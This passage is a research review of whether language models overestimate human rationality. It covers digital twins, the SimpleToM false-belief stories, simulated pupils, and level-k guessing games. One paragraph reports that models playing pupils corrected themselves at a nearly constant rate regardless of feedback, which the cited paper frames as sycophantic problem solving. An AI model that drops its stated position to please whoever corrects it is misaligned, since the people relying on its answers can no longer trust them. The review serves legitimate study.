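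The two remaining experiments are less open to that objection. One used garden path sentences such as "The old man the boat", which are grammatical but mislead readers. Participants simulated by text-davinci-002 called these sentences ungrammatical more often than matched sentences with a clarifying comma, and did so for newly written examples too. The other experiment simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. In Milgram's study, 26 of 40 people continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 in the simulation. Seventy-five also continued to the end in a new scenario about submerging a sleepy driver in water, although its structure is close to Milgram's.

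### Digital twins

Later studies gave the model far more than a name. A digital twin is a language model given extensive information about a real person and asked to answer as that person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 Americans, built from their answers to a survey of over 500 questions. One test concerned anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their estimate towards it. People showed the effect when they estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Their twins did not, and 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54. The twins did show anchoring when asked the height of the tallest redwood, so the bias was missing from the first question because the model already knew the answer.

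Other gaps are harder to explain by differences in knowledge. When people repeatedly predict a random outcome, their best strategy is to predict the more likely result every time, but many mix their predictions to match the odds. About 30% of the people chose the best strategy, compared with all of the twins. Yet the twins made several other errors that people make, including judging a detailed story about a person more probable than a less detailed one that it implies.

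In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) recruited people from the same panel for 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their digital twins, run on GPT-4.1. Two of the studies, including one about fees and surcharges, had questions with objectively correct answers. Unlike the people, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge on these questions, even though each prompt included the person's answers to 85 questions about cognitive ability, which showed some of that person's mistakes.

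The mega-study also gives a reason to be cautious about the Ultimatum Game. People tend to keep whichever option is preselected for them. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classic result was in the training data. A simulated participant may therefore make a human mistake because psychologists have written about it, but not make the same mistake in an unfamiliar setting.

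### Predicting people who cannot know

The models in these studies were playing people, whereas *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models' predictions about people, using 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone doesn't know something important. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are mouldy. The researchers asked models whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after telling them she had paid, whether that was reasonable. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three human annotators judged valid.

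These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the 21 models in a later version of the paper. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The models nearly always recognized that Mary does not know about the mould, but often predicted her behaviour as if she did. The scores for judging her behaviour are more informative because several are far below the 50% or so expected from guessing. A model that scores 15% is consistently judging that Mary was wrong to ignore mould she could not see. An observer who made this error and saw her pay for the chips might conclude that she doesn't mind eating mouldy ones.

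Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's score for predicting behaviour from 49.5% to 62.8% but left Llama-3.1-405B's about the same. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning covered the danger of the snake but not how the neighbour could know about it, and the model predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

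Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. The model evidently had the relevant information but had not used it. The reminder helped the other two models less. GPT-4o still scored only 42.2% on judgment, and Llama-3.1-405B 25.8%.

The design may exaggerate the error. Writers do not usually mention mould unless it is going to matter, so a reader has some reason to expect Mary to find it. "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, since paying for mouldy chips is a bad outcome even if the buyer didn't know about the mould. These points explain some of the low judgment scores better than they explain the predictions. The annotators read the same stories and agreed on what an unaware person would do next.

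### Simulated pupils

Developers of tutoring software and exams want to test their material on simulated pupils, but a pupil who never makes mistakes is useless for this. *StudentSim* (2026) calls this problem a "competence paradox": a capable model told to play a learner with partial knowledge falls back on its own reasoning and its tendency to be helpful.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, measured the problem with reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They told six models to answer as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11 and added that the pupil might not always be right. Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as a real one. The real pupils in this comparison got 68.7% right on average, while the simulated ones got between 95.6% and 98.5%, depending on the model. Almost all of the simulated scores were near the top, and random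 guessing produced a distribution of scores closer to the real one than any model did.

More capable models were slightly worse at simulating pupils realistically. GPT-5.4's simulated pupils scored 97.4%, compared with 95.8% for GPT-4o-mini's, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's scored 98.5%, compared with 97.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that in mathematics, too, the models that did poorly on the questions were better at simulating pupils. The models in the reading study had all been trained to follow instructions, so the differences between them probably reflect capability, which complicates the conjecture about alignment training.

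Adding mistakes at random is not enough. Balog and Bakken flipped correct answers until the simulated pupils' average score matched the real pupils', but the correlation between how hard each question was for the two groups was near zero. A memory limit worked better. The model read the text, noted at most four facts, and then answered from those notes without the text. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this cut the gap in average score from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. But the simulated pupils still often made mistakes on different questions from the real pupils, and the correlation in question difficulty was only 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two halves of the real pupils.

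When told to answer as an average pupil, some models score too high and others too low. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from a US national assessment and told them to answer as an average pupil in grade 4, 8 or 12. A perfect simulation would score at the 50th percentile of real pupils. OpenAI's o3-mini stayed above the 98th in mathematics in all three grades. But Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, dropped from the 98th percentile to the 5th in grade 4 reading when told to play an average pupil, and GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from the 71st to the 12th in grade 8 mathematics. No combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across both subjects and all grades.

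A convincing simulated pupil also has to make realistic mistakes. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had trouble producing the incorrect answers that pupils give. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) examined how simulated pupils respond to feedback after a mistake. Pupils who hold a particular misconception should abandon it when feedback addresses it and otherwise tend to keep it. But the pupils simulated by seven models corrected themselves at a high and nearly constant rate, whatever the feedback was.

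### Knowledge, error or bias?

A model can make people too ideal by giving them too much knowledge, too few slips or too little bias. The aluminium question, the questions about fees and the mouldy chips are cases of too much knowledge. In the first two, the simulated person knows a fact that the real one does not. In the third, the model correctly answers that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but then predicts her actions as if she did. The pupils who drop their misconceptions too easily are also an example of too much knowledge, because a misconception is a false belief.

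In the reading test, the simulated participants differed from real pupils mainly by making too few slips. The answers were in the text, so real pupils mostly went wrong because of limited memory, attention or effort. But their mistakes clustered on particular questions, a pattern that a single setting for random error, like β in the Boltzmann formula, would not capture.

The clearest example of a missing human bias is the twins' perfect strategy for predicting random outcomes, since people don't need extra facts to make mistakes on that task. Another is the absence of the default effect in the new experiment. None of the three idealizations appears in the Ultimatum Game, at least with text-davinci-002, whose simulated players gave up money much as people do.

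Simulated participants can also share people's bias on average but disagree with each other too little. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) simulated nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models often reproduced the average human bias but not the spread of people's answers. Peng and colleagues' digital twins varied too little on 154 of 164 measures.

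## Judging how far opponents think ahead

Unlike in a gamble or a quiz, the best move in a game against other people depends on how well they will play, so a player who overrates them can lose by being too clever. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) ran five language models through 16 versions of a number-guessing game that economists have long used to study how far players think ahead. An announcement from their university, HSE, titled *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, describes the models as playing "too smart" and losing. The study's results only partly support that headline.

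### The number-guessing game

The 28 models Kim tested played a game in which everyone secretly picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to a fraction p of the average wins. Kim set p to 2/3, so if the average is 36, the number closest to 24 wins.

The average cannot exceed 100, so with p = 2/3 the winning number cannot exceed 66.7, and nobody has a reason to guess higher. If everyone sees this, the winning number cannot exceed 44.4. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to 29.6, then further and further towards 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Zero is a good guess only for someone who expects the others to follow the argument to its end, but people don't reason that far. In Rosemarie Nagel's original experiments from 1995, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10.

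Level-k reasoning is a more realistic account of how people play. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses p × 50, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and in general

guess at level k = 50 × p^k

For p = 2/3, the guesses are 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and so on. For p = 1/2, they are 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25.

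*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) fits both the level-k model and the cognitive hierarchy model. Level-k makes the slightly odd assumption that a level-3 player thinks everyone else is at exactly level 2. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels, in proportions that come from a Poisson distribution with mean τ. A higher τ means more steps of reasoning on average. With τ = 1.5, a player who takes two steps expects 40% of the others to take none and 60% to take one. The player therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7.

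In both models, a player's guess reflects their beliefs about other people as well as their own ability. Someone who could easily follow the argument down to 0 will still guess 22 if they expect the others to guess 33.

### Sixteen scenarios and two headlines

Alekseenko and colleagues took their scenarios from five earlier studies with human players. Each prompt gave the rules, the number of players and a description of the opponents, who might be first-year economics students, a conference audience, or people who were angry or sad. The published version tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 50 answers from each model in each scenario. An early version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B instead of the last three.

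The models usually guessed lower than the people in the original experiments had, and the researchers concluded that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. The models' opponents were only described in a line of the prompt, so the models could neither win nor lose. But the university presented this result as the models losing, while *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026), an article about the same study on the psychology news site PsyPost, described them as "often outperforming humans".

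### What average did the models expect?

A guess below the human average is not evidence that a model overestimates how far people think ahead, because the winning guess is also below that average. The students in Nagel's experiment guessed 36.73 on average, and the winning number was two-thirds of that, about 24.5. A model that predicted those students perfectly would have guessed about 12 points below their average.

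A better check is to divide each guess by p, which gives the average that would make it the winning number. In the early version, GPT-4o's mean guess against these students was 21.2, so it implies an average of about 32, against a real one of 37. (A player's own guess also counts towards the average. Allowing for that would raise the implied figures by 2 or 3%.)

The table does this for the four many-player games whose original human average is known. The figures for the newer models come from a reworded prompt the researchers used to check their results.

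| Version | Model | Students, p = 1/2 | Students, p = 2/3 | First-year economics students, p = 2/3 | Game theorists, p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | **Real average** | **27** | **37** | **29** | **19** |
| Early | GPT-4o | 34 | 32 | 36 | 9 |
| Early | GPT-4o mini | 29 | 27 | 34 | 6 |
| Early | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | 27 | 34 | 11 |
| Early | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| Early | Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 54 | 63 | 57 |
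| Published, reworded | GPT-4o | 41 | 28 | 34 | 31 |
| Published, reworded | GPT-4o mini | 50 | 50 | 49 | 43 |
| Published, reworded | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Published, reworded | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 11 | 34 | 4 |
| Published, reworded | Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 10 | 20 | 6 |

A figure below the real average means the model guessed as if people were more sophisticated than they are. For the newer models, 11 of the 20 figures are too low and nine are too high. For the older ones, ten are too low, nine are too high and one is almost exactly right. Llama 4 Maverick overestimated the sophistication of all four groups, while Llama-3.1-8B underestimated it for all four. GPT-4o mini guessed almost as if everyone chose at random when given the reworded prompt.

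The early results suggest that the models gave too much weight to how a group was labelled, rather than overestimating people's rationality in general. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed about 23 against the first-year economists, when 19.5 would have won, and between 4 and 7 against the game theorists, when 12.7 would have won. They underestimated how far the beginners think ahead and overestimated how far the experts do. The real averages of the two groups differ by 10 points, but the averages implied by these three models' guesses differ by 23 to 28.

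Even that pattern did not hold in the published version, where GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 all guessed above 12.7 against the game theorists, with both the main prompt and the reworded one. GPT-4o's mean guess against them was 5.9 in the early version and 20.6 with the reworded prompt. A further wording, which set the game in a television show, produced much lower guesses from GPT-4o and Claude. The paper also describes the game theorists inconsistently, so I would put less weight on the last column than on the others.

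Kim's result fits the mixed evidence. The median guess against human opponents was 20, which implies an expected average of 30. The groups of students in the table averaged 29 and 37 in the same game.

The published version also compares Llama models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers emphasize that the largest model played closest to the equilibrium. It was also closest to the winning number in all four games in the table. Against Nagel's students with p = 2/3, for example, the mean guess fell from 53.0 for the smallest model to 17.7 for the largest, and 24.5 would have won. The smallest models mostly guessed around 40 or 50, so a more sophisticated model could guess much lower and still be closer to the winning number. The largest model guessed too low in that game, but too high against the first-year economists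 (29.4, when 19.5 would have won).

### Predicting a student or playing one

The prompt described each model as having the same skills as its opponents, so a model facing first-year students was, in a sense, a first-year student too. In the reworded version, the players shared "identical ability, knowledge, intelligence, and education".

Some models evidently took the instruction as a role to play. In one scenario in the early version, the opponents had low scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Claude began its explanation with "As someone with a low cognitive reflection test score" and said it chose 35 to avoid overthinking.

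This changes what counts as a correct answer. A model that is predicting its opponents should guess p times their average, but a model that is playing one of them should guess what they guess, so its guesses should be compared with the human average. The second reading supports the headline claim much better, since 17 of the 20 mean guesses by the newer models were below the human average, as were 17 of the 20 by the older ones. The models were usually too sophisticated as simulated participants, but their guesses erred in both directions as predictions. The prompt is somewhere between the two, so we cannot tell from the study which reading is right. Asking each model directly what average it expected would have settled this.

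The models did adjust their guesses to their opponents. With the main prompt, all five newer models guessed lower against conference audiences than against students, lower against people with high reflection scores than against people with low ones, and higher against angry people than against calm ones. People's guesses differed in the same directions in the human experiments. The models could therefore be of some use to someone who only needs to predict which of two groups will think further ahead, even if the size of the difference is wrong.

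### One opponent

With only two players, the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 30 and 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30, so the player who chose 30 wins. Choosing 0 is therefore a weakly dominant strategy, meaning it is never worse than any other choice, whatever the opponent does. A player can find it without predicting how people will behave.

In the experiment that Alekseenko and colleagues replicated, only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of a professional conference audience chose 0, the dominant choice. The language models also did poorly. The researchers had GPT-4o classify the models' explanations, and none identified 0 as dominant. With the reworded prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 19.7 on average against a student and 1.0 against a conference delegate, although 0 was the best choice against both.

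These models went through the familiar steps from 50 downwards in a game where the steps were unnecessary, so they were not simply perfect reasoners who projected their own rationality onto others. One of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview, did better and was almost indistinguishable from a fully rational player in Kader and Lee's two-player version.

### When the game is less familiar

Language models' training data includes a great deal about the number-guessing game. In one explanation from the early version, Claude named the game, noted that people tend to stop after two or three steps of reasoning, and chose 14 to guess slightly lower than they would. This is a sensible use of the literature, but it may not work for games that have been written about less.

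Kader and Lee tested six models, asking each for 100 independent answers per game. In the standard version with 11 players and p = 2/3, the fitted number of steps was 4.42 for o1-preview and 4.00 for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking, compared with 0.86 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The estimate for people was 0.00, with an interval extending to 1.09. But the human estimate was 3.01 in a version that did not specify the number of players and used human data from a different experiment. Because the human estimate varies so much, it is not much use for measuring how far the models exceed people.

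The researchers then set p to 4/3. Each step of reasoning now raises the guess, from 50 to 66.7 to 88.9, and the equilibrium is 100. Although the logic is the same, the estimate fell to zero for five of the six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, and to 0.95 for o1-preview, compared with 0.36 for people. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. If that's right, a low guess in the standard game may partly reflect knowledge of the game rather than a belief that the other players are sophisticated.

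The money request game gives the clearest result in the opposite direction. Two players each ask for a whole number of dollars from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other receives an extra $20. Asking for $20 is safe, $19 is the best reply to $20, $18 is the best reply to $19, and so on. Each dollar below $20 therefore counts as one level of reasoning.

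No single number is an equilibrium, because the other player could always undercut it, so in equilibrium the players randomize among numbers that each pay $20 on average. Asking for m pays m plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for m + 1, so that chance must be (20 − m)/20. The chances are therefore 5% for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, 25% for 16 and the remaining 25% for 15. Fully rational players who expected each other to be fully rational would rarely ask for 19 or 20.

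People in the original experiment mostly chose 18 and 17, and Kader and Lee estimate that they reasoned 3.14 steps ahead. The estimates for the six models range from 0 to 1.21. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is a partial exception, since it matches or exceeds people under the level-k model. Its answers fell into separate clusters, which the cognitive hierarchy model cannot fit well. The other models showed little reasoning beyond level 1, and some of their answers looked random.

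A model that asks for 19 is giving the best reply to someone who plays it safe. Against people who mostly ask for 18 or 17, it should ask for 17 or 16. If these answers reflect a view of the opponent at all, the models underestimated how far ahead people think. Alekseenko and colleagues also point to earlier work in which models were less sophisticated than people in this game, and accept that language models do not always overestimate others' sophistication.

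### One level instead of a mixture

A model's average guess can also match the human average without reproducing the spread of human guesses. People's guesses vary because some people stop after one step of reasoning, some after two, and a few follow the reasoning to its end. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether repeated answers from one model reproduce that spread, using six sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 and several settings for each.

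Each model's guesses clustered at one or two values. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. Raising the temperature spread out some models' guesses but did not create separate groups for shallow and deep reasoning. Teo found that mixing models with different settings brought the spread much closer to the human one, which makes sense if the missing variety comes from differences between people rather than variation within each person.

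The guess of 44.44 is hard to interpret as a level. It lies between levels 0 and 1, and it would be the right guess only if the other players averaged 66.7, which is above the average of 50 expected from random guessing. But it also equals 100 × (2/3)², the limit after two rounds of ruling out guesses that cannot win, so the model may have started the equilibrium argument and stopped partway. Guesses may also not reflect beliefs about other players at all. The 3-billion model guessed about 0.9, close to perfect rationality, when Teo stored its weights at 4-bit precision, and about 44.5 at 8-bit precision. Storing the weights at lower precision is unlikely to have made the model expect people to be more rational.

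Teo's second game had ten rounds. In each round, four players received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a shared pot, which paid every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it. The group gains from contributions, but players lose 0.6 tokens on each token they contribute, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. People start by contributing around half their tokens and then cut back by about 0.9 tokens a round. The models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size. These models are old and small by 2026 standards, and Teo notes that larger models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round.

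People also adapt better to an opponent's habits. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared how six models and human players did at rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs. The first program repeated a winning move and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its last one. The second repeated a losing move and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one beats. People beat the first program by 6.3 points on average and the second by 24.7. The models beat the first by 14.6 points but lost to the second by 15.6. With this version's payoffs, a player who chose at random, playing paper half of the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, would have broken even on average against any opponent. The models therefore did worse against the second program than a rational player who learned nothing about it.

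### A rational baseline without the human part?

In a theoretical paper, Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a general explanation for the differences between models and people:

human choice = strategic baseline + δ
model choice = strategic baseline

The baseline is what standard theory prescribes, and δ is how people systematically deviate from it because their ability to compute is limited. Models' training data includes worked solutions to famous games, so they can retrieve the baseline without doing the computation in which people make mistakes. In an unfamiliar game, they should make different errors from people's.

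The idea fits some of the evidence, including the low guesses in the standard number game and the collapse when p rises above 1, but it fits other results badly. Most models missed the textbook solution to the two-player number game. Teo's own literature survey includes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model was further from the standard baseline than people were. One of Aher and colleagues' models also departed from the baseline by rejecting unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game.

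Teo allows a baseline other than the Nash equilibrium, such as level-k reasoning, where the equilibrium is implausible. This makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any guess in the number game is close to what some level predicts. The proposed test on new games is more promising, provided that researchers fix the baseline in advance and check that the game does not appear in the training data.

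## How reasoning, training and type of task change the result

Whether a model appears to overestimate people's rationality can depend on the conditions of the test. When GPT-4o predicted which gambles people would choose, its answers followed expected value closely only if it reasoned in writing first. This suggests that written reasoning may be a cause, but models that reason well have also been trained differently, and the effect depends on the kind of decision. Most of the experiments on these causes recorded models' own choices, which are weaker evidence of how they expect people to act.

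### Written reasoning

Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer, while conversational models usually answer straight away. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compares the two kinds on risky choices that the models made for themselves. Twenty models and 360 people in the United States chose between the same three pairs of gambles. One pair offered an 80% chance of $5,000 or a sure $3,500. Another offered a 33% chance of $100 or a 34% chance of $96, whose expected values differ by 36 cents. Each pair also appeared as losses, and the options came either with stated odds or as a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

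The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. The leading conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed below 0.5. People's correlation was only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The conversational models also matched people poorly, as the highest correlation between any leading model and the human choices was 0.42.

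The researchers fitted a form of prospect theory to the choices with stated odds, with one rationality parameter β for gains and another for losses. They capped both at 1,000 during fitting.

| Who chose | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 802 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 711 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 | 857 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 244 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 | 149 |
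| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 42 |
| People | 96 | 0.01 |

The fitted attitudes to risk and probability were about the same for people and for nearly all the models. On this reading, the reasoning models differed from people mainly in making fewer random choices. But three pairs of gambles can't reliably separate noise from bias. A version of the theory with a single β and a separate parameter for loss aversion had the same average error on the human choices, and in that version the difference is explained by people's extreme risk aversion and distorted probabilities instead.

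The comparison also doesn't show whether the result came from the reasoning models' training or from the reasoning they wrote before each answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two by testing Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with written reasoning on or off. The researchers offered each model a choice between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with an average payout 5% to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 switched sharply to the gamble once its average payout was higher than the sure amount. Without written reasoning, the models' choices often barely changed with the gamble's average payout.

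Liu and colleagues' prompts are open to doubt because they all mentioned the goal of maximizing dollars. The prompts in this experiment did not tell the models to maximize money, and a reasoning model can evidently still follow expected value, at least when it chooses for itself. Qwen3's fitted utility for gains was close to linear, it used the stated probabilities almost unchanged, and it showed little of the loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman found in people.

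However, written reasoning did not make the models rational on every task. People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. With reasoning on, the same Qwen3 model would sell everyday objects for $5.17 on average but pay up to $7.89 to buy them, so a trader could profit by buying a mug from it and selling it back. Most of the models Tak and colleagues tested also nearly always preferred an urn with known 50/50 odds to one with unknown odds, a much stronger preference than people typically show. And the longer Qwen3 had to wait for a payment, the smaller the premium it required. The models tended to maximize expected value when the prompt gave payoffs and probabilities to multiply, but on other tasks their answers often matched neither rational choice nor human behavior.

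It was also only a default. When the prompt told Qwen3 to pretend to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When told to feel anger, it gambled even when that lowered the expected value. The model was playing a person here, and it exaggerated the effect of both emotions. In its written reasoning, it took the emotion as a premise and worked out what a frightened or angry person ought to choose.

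*Mind the (DH) Gap!* seems to offer only weak evidence against written reasoning as the cause. It reports that asking for a one-sentence justification moved most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them back. This test has little bearing on reasoning that comes before the answer, because the prompts asked for the letter A or B "plus" an explanation. A model could therefore write its choice first, and an explanation written afterward cannot have influenced that choice.

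### Training

The text that models learn from may make people seem more rational than they are, because writers revise their work, give reasons for their decisions, and print the correct solution after a puzzle. If this were the main cause, the tendency should already appear in base models, which have learned only to predict text.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers. They measured the models' predictions of people's decisions, rather than the models' own choices, using the probabilities each model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject". No model wrote out its reasoning, so the comparison separates the effect of training from that of a chain of thought.

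One data set contained 2,416 games in which two players each choose once between two options. The players' actual choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium. The tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. Tuning moved the predictions closer to the equilibrium, but it also made them more accurate. The tuned model predicted human choices better than its base model in 57 of 71 pairs. These results give no sign that base models overestimate people's rationality. Aher and colleagues' base model, davinci, didn't give suspiciously exact answers either. This evidence against the text explanation is still limited, because a base model's noisy predictions will correlate weakly with everything, whatever picture of people the model has learned.

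Aher and colleagues suspected that their simulated participants were too accurate because of preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that human raters like. But when Shapira and colleagues compared 90 pairs of tuned and untuned models on 1,001 lotteries from Marantz and Plonsky's collection, the tuned model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 62 pairs. Tuning evidently did not stop models from predicting which gambles people like, though tuned models may still overestimate how much people agree, because correlation does not measure whether predictions are too extreme.

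In games with several rounds, the result reversed. Shapira and colleagues used 10,050 decisions by people bargaining over money, negotiating a price, deciding whether to trust a seller, or playing repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The base model predicted these decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. It was still ahead by about five to one when both models received the same plain-text prompt. In the bargaining and negotiation games, the base models were ahead by 105 to 3 when the models were told to predict what a human would do.

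The researchers suggest that raters reward cooperative and fair behaviour, so tuned models learn to expect conduct that people approve of, while real players also bluff and retaliate. Even if this is right, expecting people to behave well is different from expecting them to act rationally, as models did in the gambling experiments. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, people approve of cooperation, but the rational choice for a selfish player is to betray. The count of wins also does not show the direction of the tuned models' errors.

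The base models may simply be better at continuing a pattern. From the second round, the transcript contains the person's earlier decisions, which help predict the next one. In bargaining, the tuned models won 61 to 32 in the first round, when there was no pattern to continue, and lost 82 to 4 in later rounds. Either explanation fits these numbers. Tuning also usually combines imitation of example answers with preference training, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

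A third possibility is that rewards for correct answers, now a standard part of training reasoning models, teach a model to look for the right answer even when asked what somebody would do. The best evidence comes from the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a copy of each model from every stage of training. The models first imitate example answers, then learn from preferences between answers, and finally receive rewards for answers that a program can verify. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* tested these copies on its gambles, again recording the models' own choices.

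With stated odds, the 7-billion-parameter thinking version already had a β of 1,000 for gains after the imitation stage, before it had received any reward for correct answers, so the reward stage cannot be necessary for a β that high. Because 1,000 is the limit, the later stages had little room to show an effect. With payoff histories, β for gains started below the limit and rose after the preference stage in all three model lines, from 22 to 1,000 in the smaller thinking model, from 418 to 1,000 in the larger one, and from 1.4 to 2.9 in the conversational one. The paper reports no systematic effect of the later stages. These rises suggest that preference tuning may make choices more consistent, but fits to three pairs of gambles are too unstable to establish it.

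The conversational Olmo model started from the first version of the thinking model and was then trained to imitate a separate set of examples. Its β for gains when the odds were stated fell from 1,000 to 309. Training can apparently weaken the tendency as well as produce it, but the conversational model also stopped writing out its reasoning, which could explain the drop by itself.

### Preferences and beliefs

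Rationality covers both what people want and what they believe, and models may treat the two differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024 and collected 100 answers to each question from every model. Six were about preferences. In one, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In a matching question, a person who has received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final sums are the same, but most people take the sure option in the first case and gamble in the second. The other ten were about beliefs, such as whether people ignore base rates when they estimate a probability.

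The researchers classified each answer as rational, the typical human mistake, or neither. The table shows how many questions the largest recent model in each family answered in a mostly human-like way and how many it answered mostly rationally.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
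| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Smaller and older models gave fewer human-like answers to preference questions and fewer correct answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to only one preference question and Claude 3 Haiku to three. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two belief questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five.

These were the models' own answers, and the questions are famous. Publications on preferences report what most people choose, whereas publications on beliefs usually explain the correct answer, so a larger model that had memorized more of both would answer more like people on preferences and more correctly on beliefs. Bini and colleagues also ran two less familiar tasks on the six models that could read charts. When forecasting a random series, the smaller models expected it to be more persistent than it was, as people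 do, while the larger models were close to its true persistence. When investing in stocks, the larger models were swayed more than the smaller ones by visually striking price movements, which also influence people's investments. Because the pattern also appeared in these less familiar tasks, memory of famous questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The researchers conjecture that training on human feedback makes the larger models' preferences more human, and that more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. They did not test this, and their models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate either cause. The comparison does conflict with the idea that preference tuning makes models more rational in general.

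The preference results also seem to conflict with the finding that reasoning models closely follow expected value. The order of the answers may explain much of this. Bini and colleagues asked for a choice, a confidence level, an explanation and a type of reasoning, apparently in that order, so the models chose before they wrote any reasons. Similarly, in the zero-shot condition on choices13k, the models agreed more with people than with expected value.

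If the same division holds when models predict people, they should overestimate people's knowledge more readily than they assume people's tastes are ideal. The exact melting points and the shopper who reacts to hidden mould fit this well. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions about gambles do not, unless a model that reasons in writing treats choosing between two sets of numbers as a problem with a correct answer.

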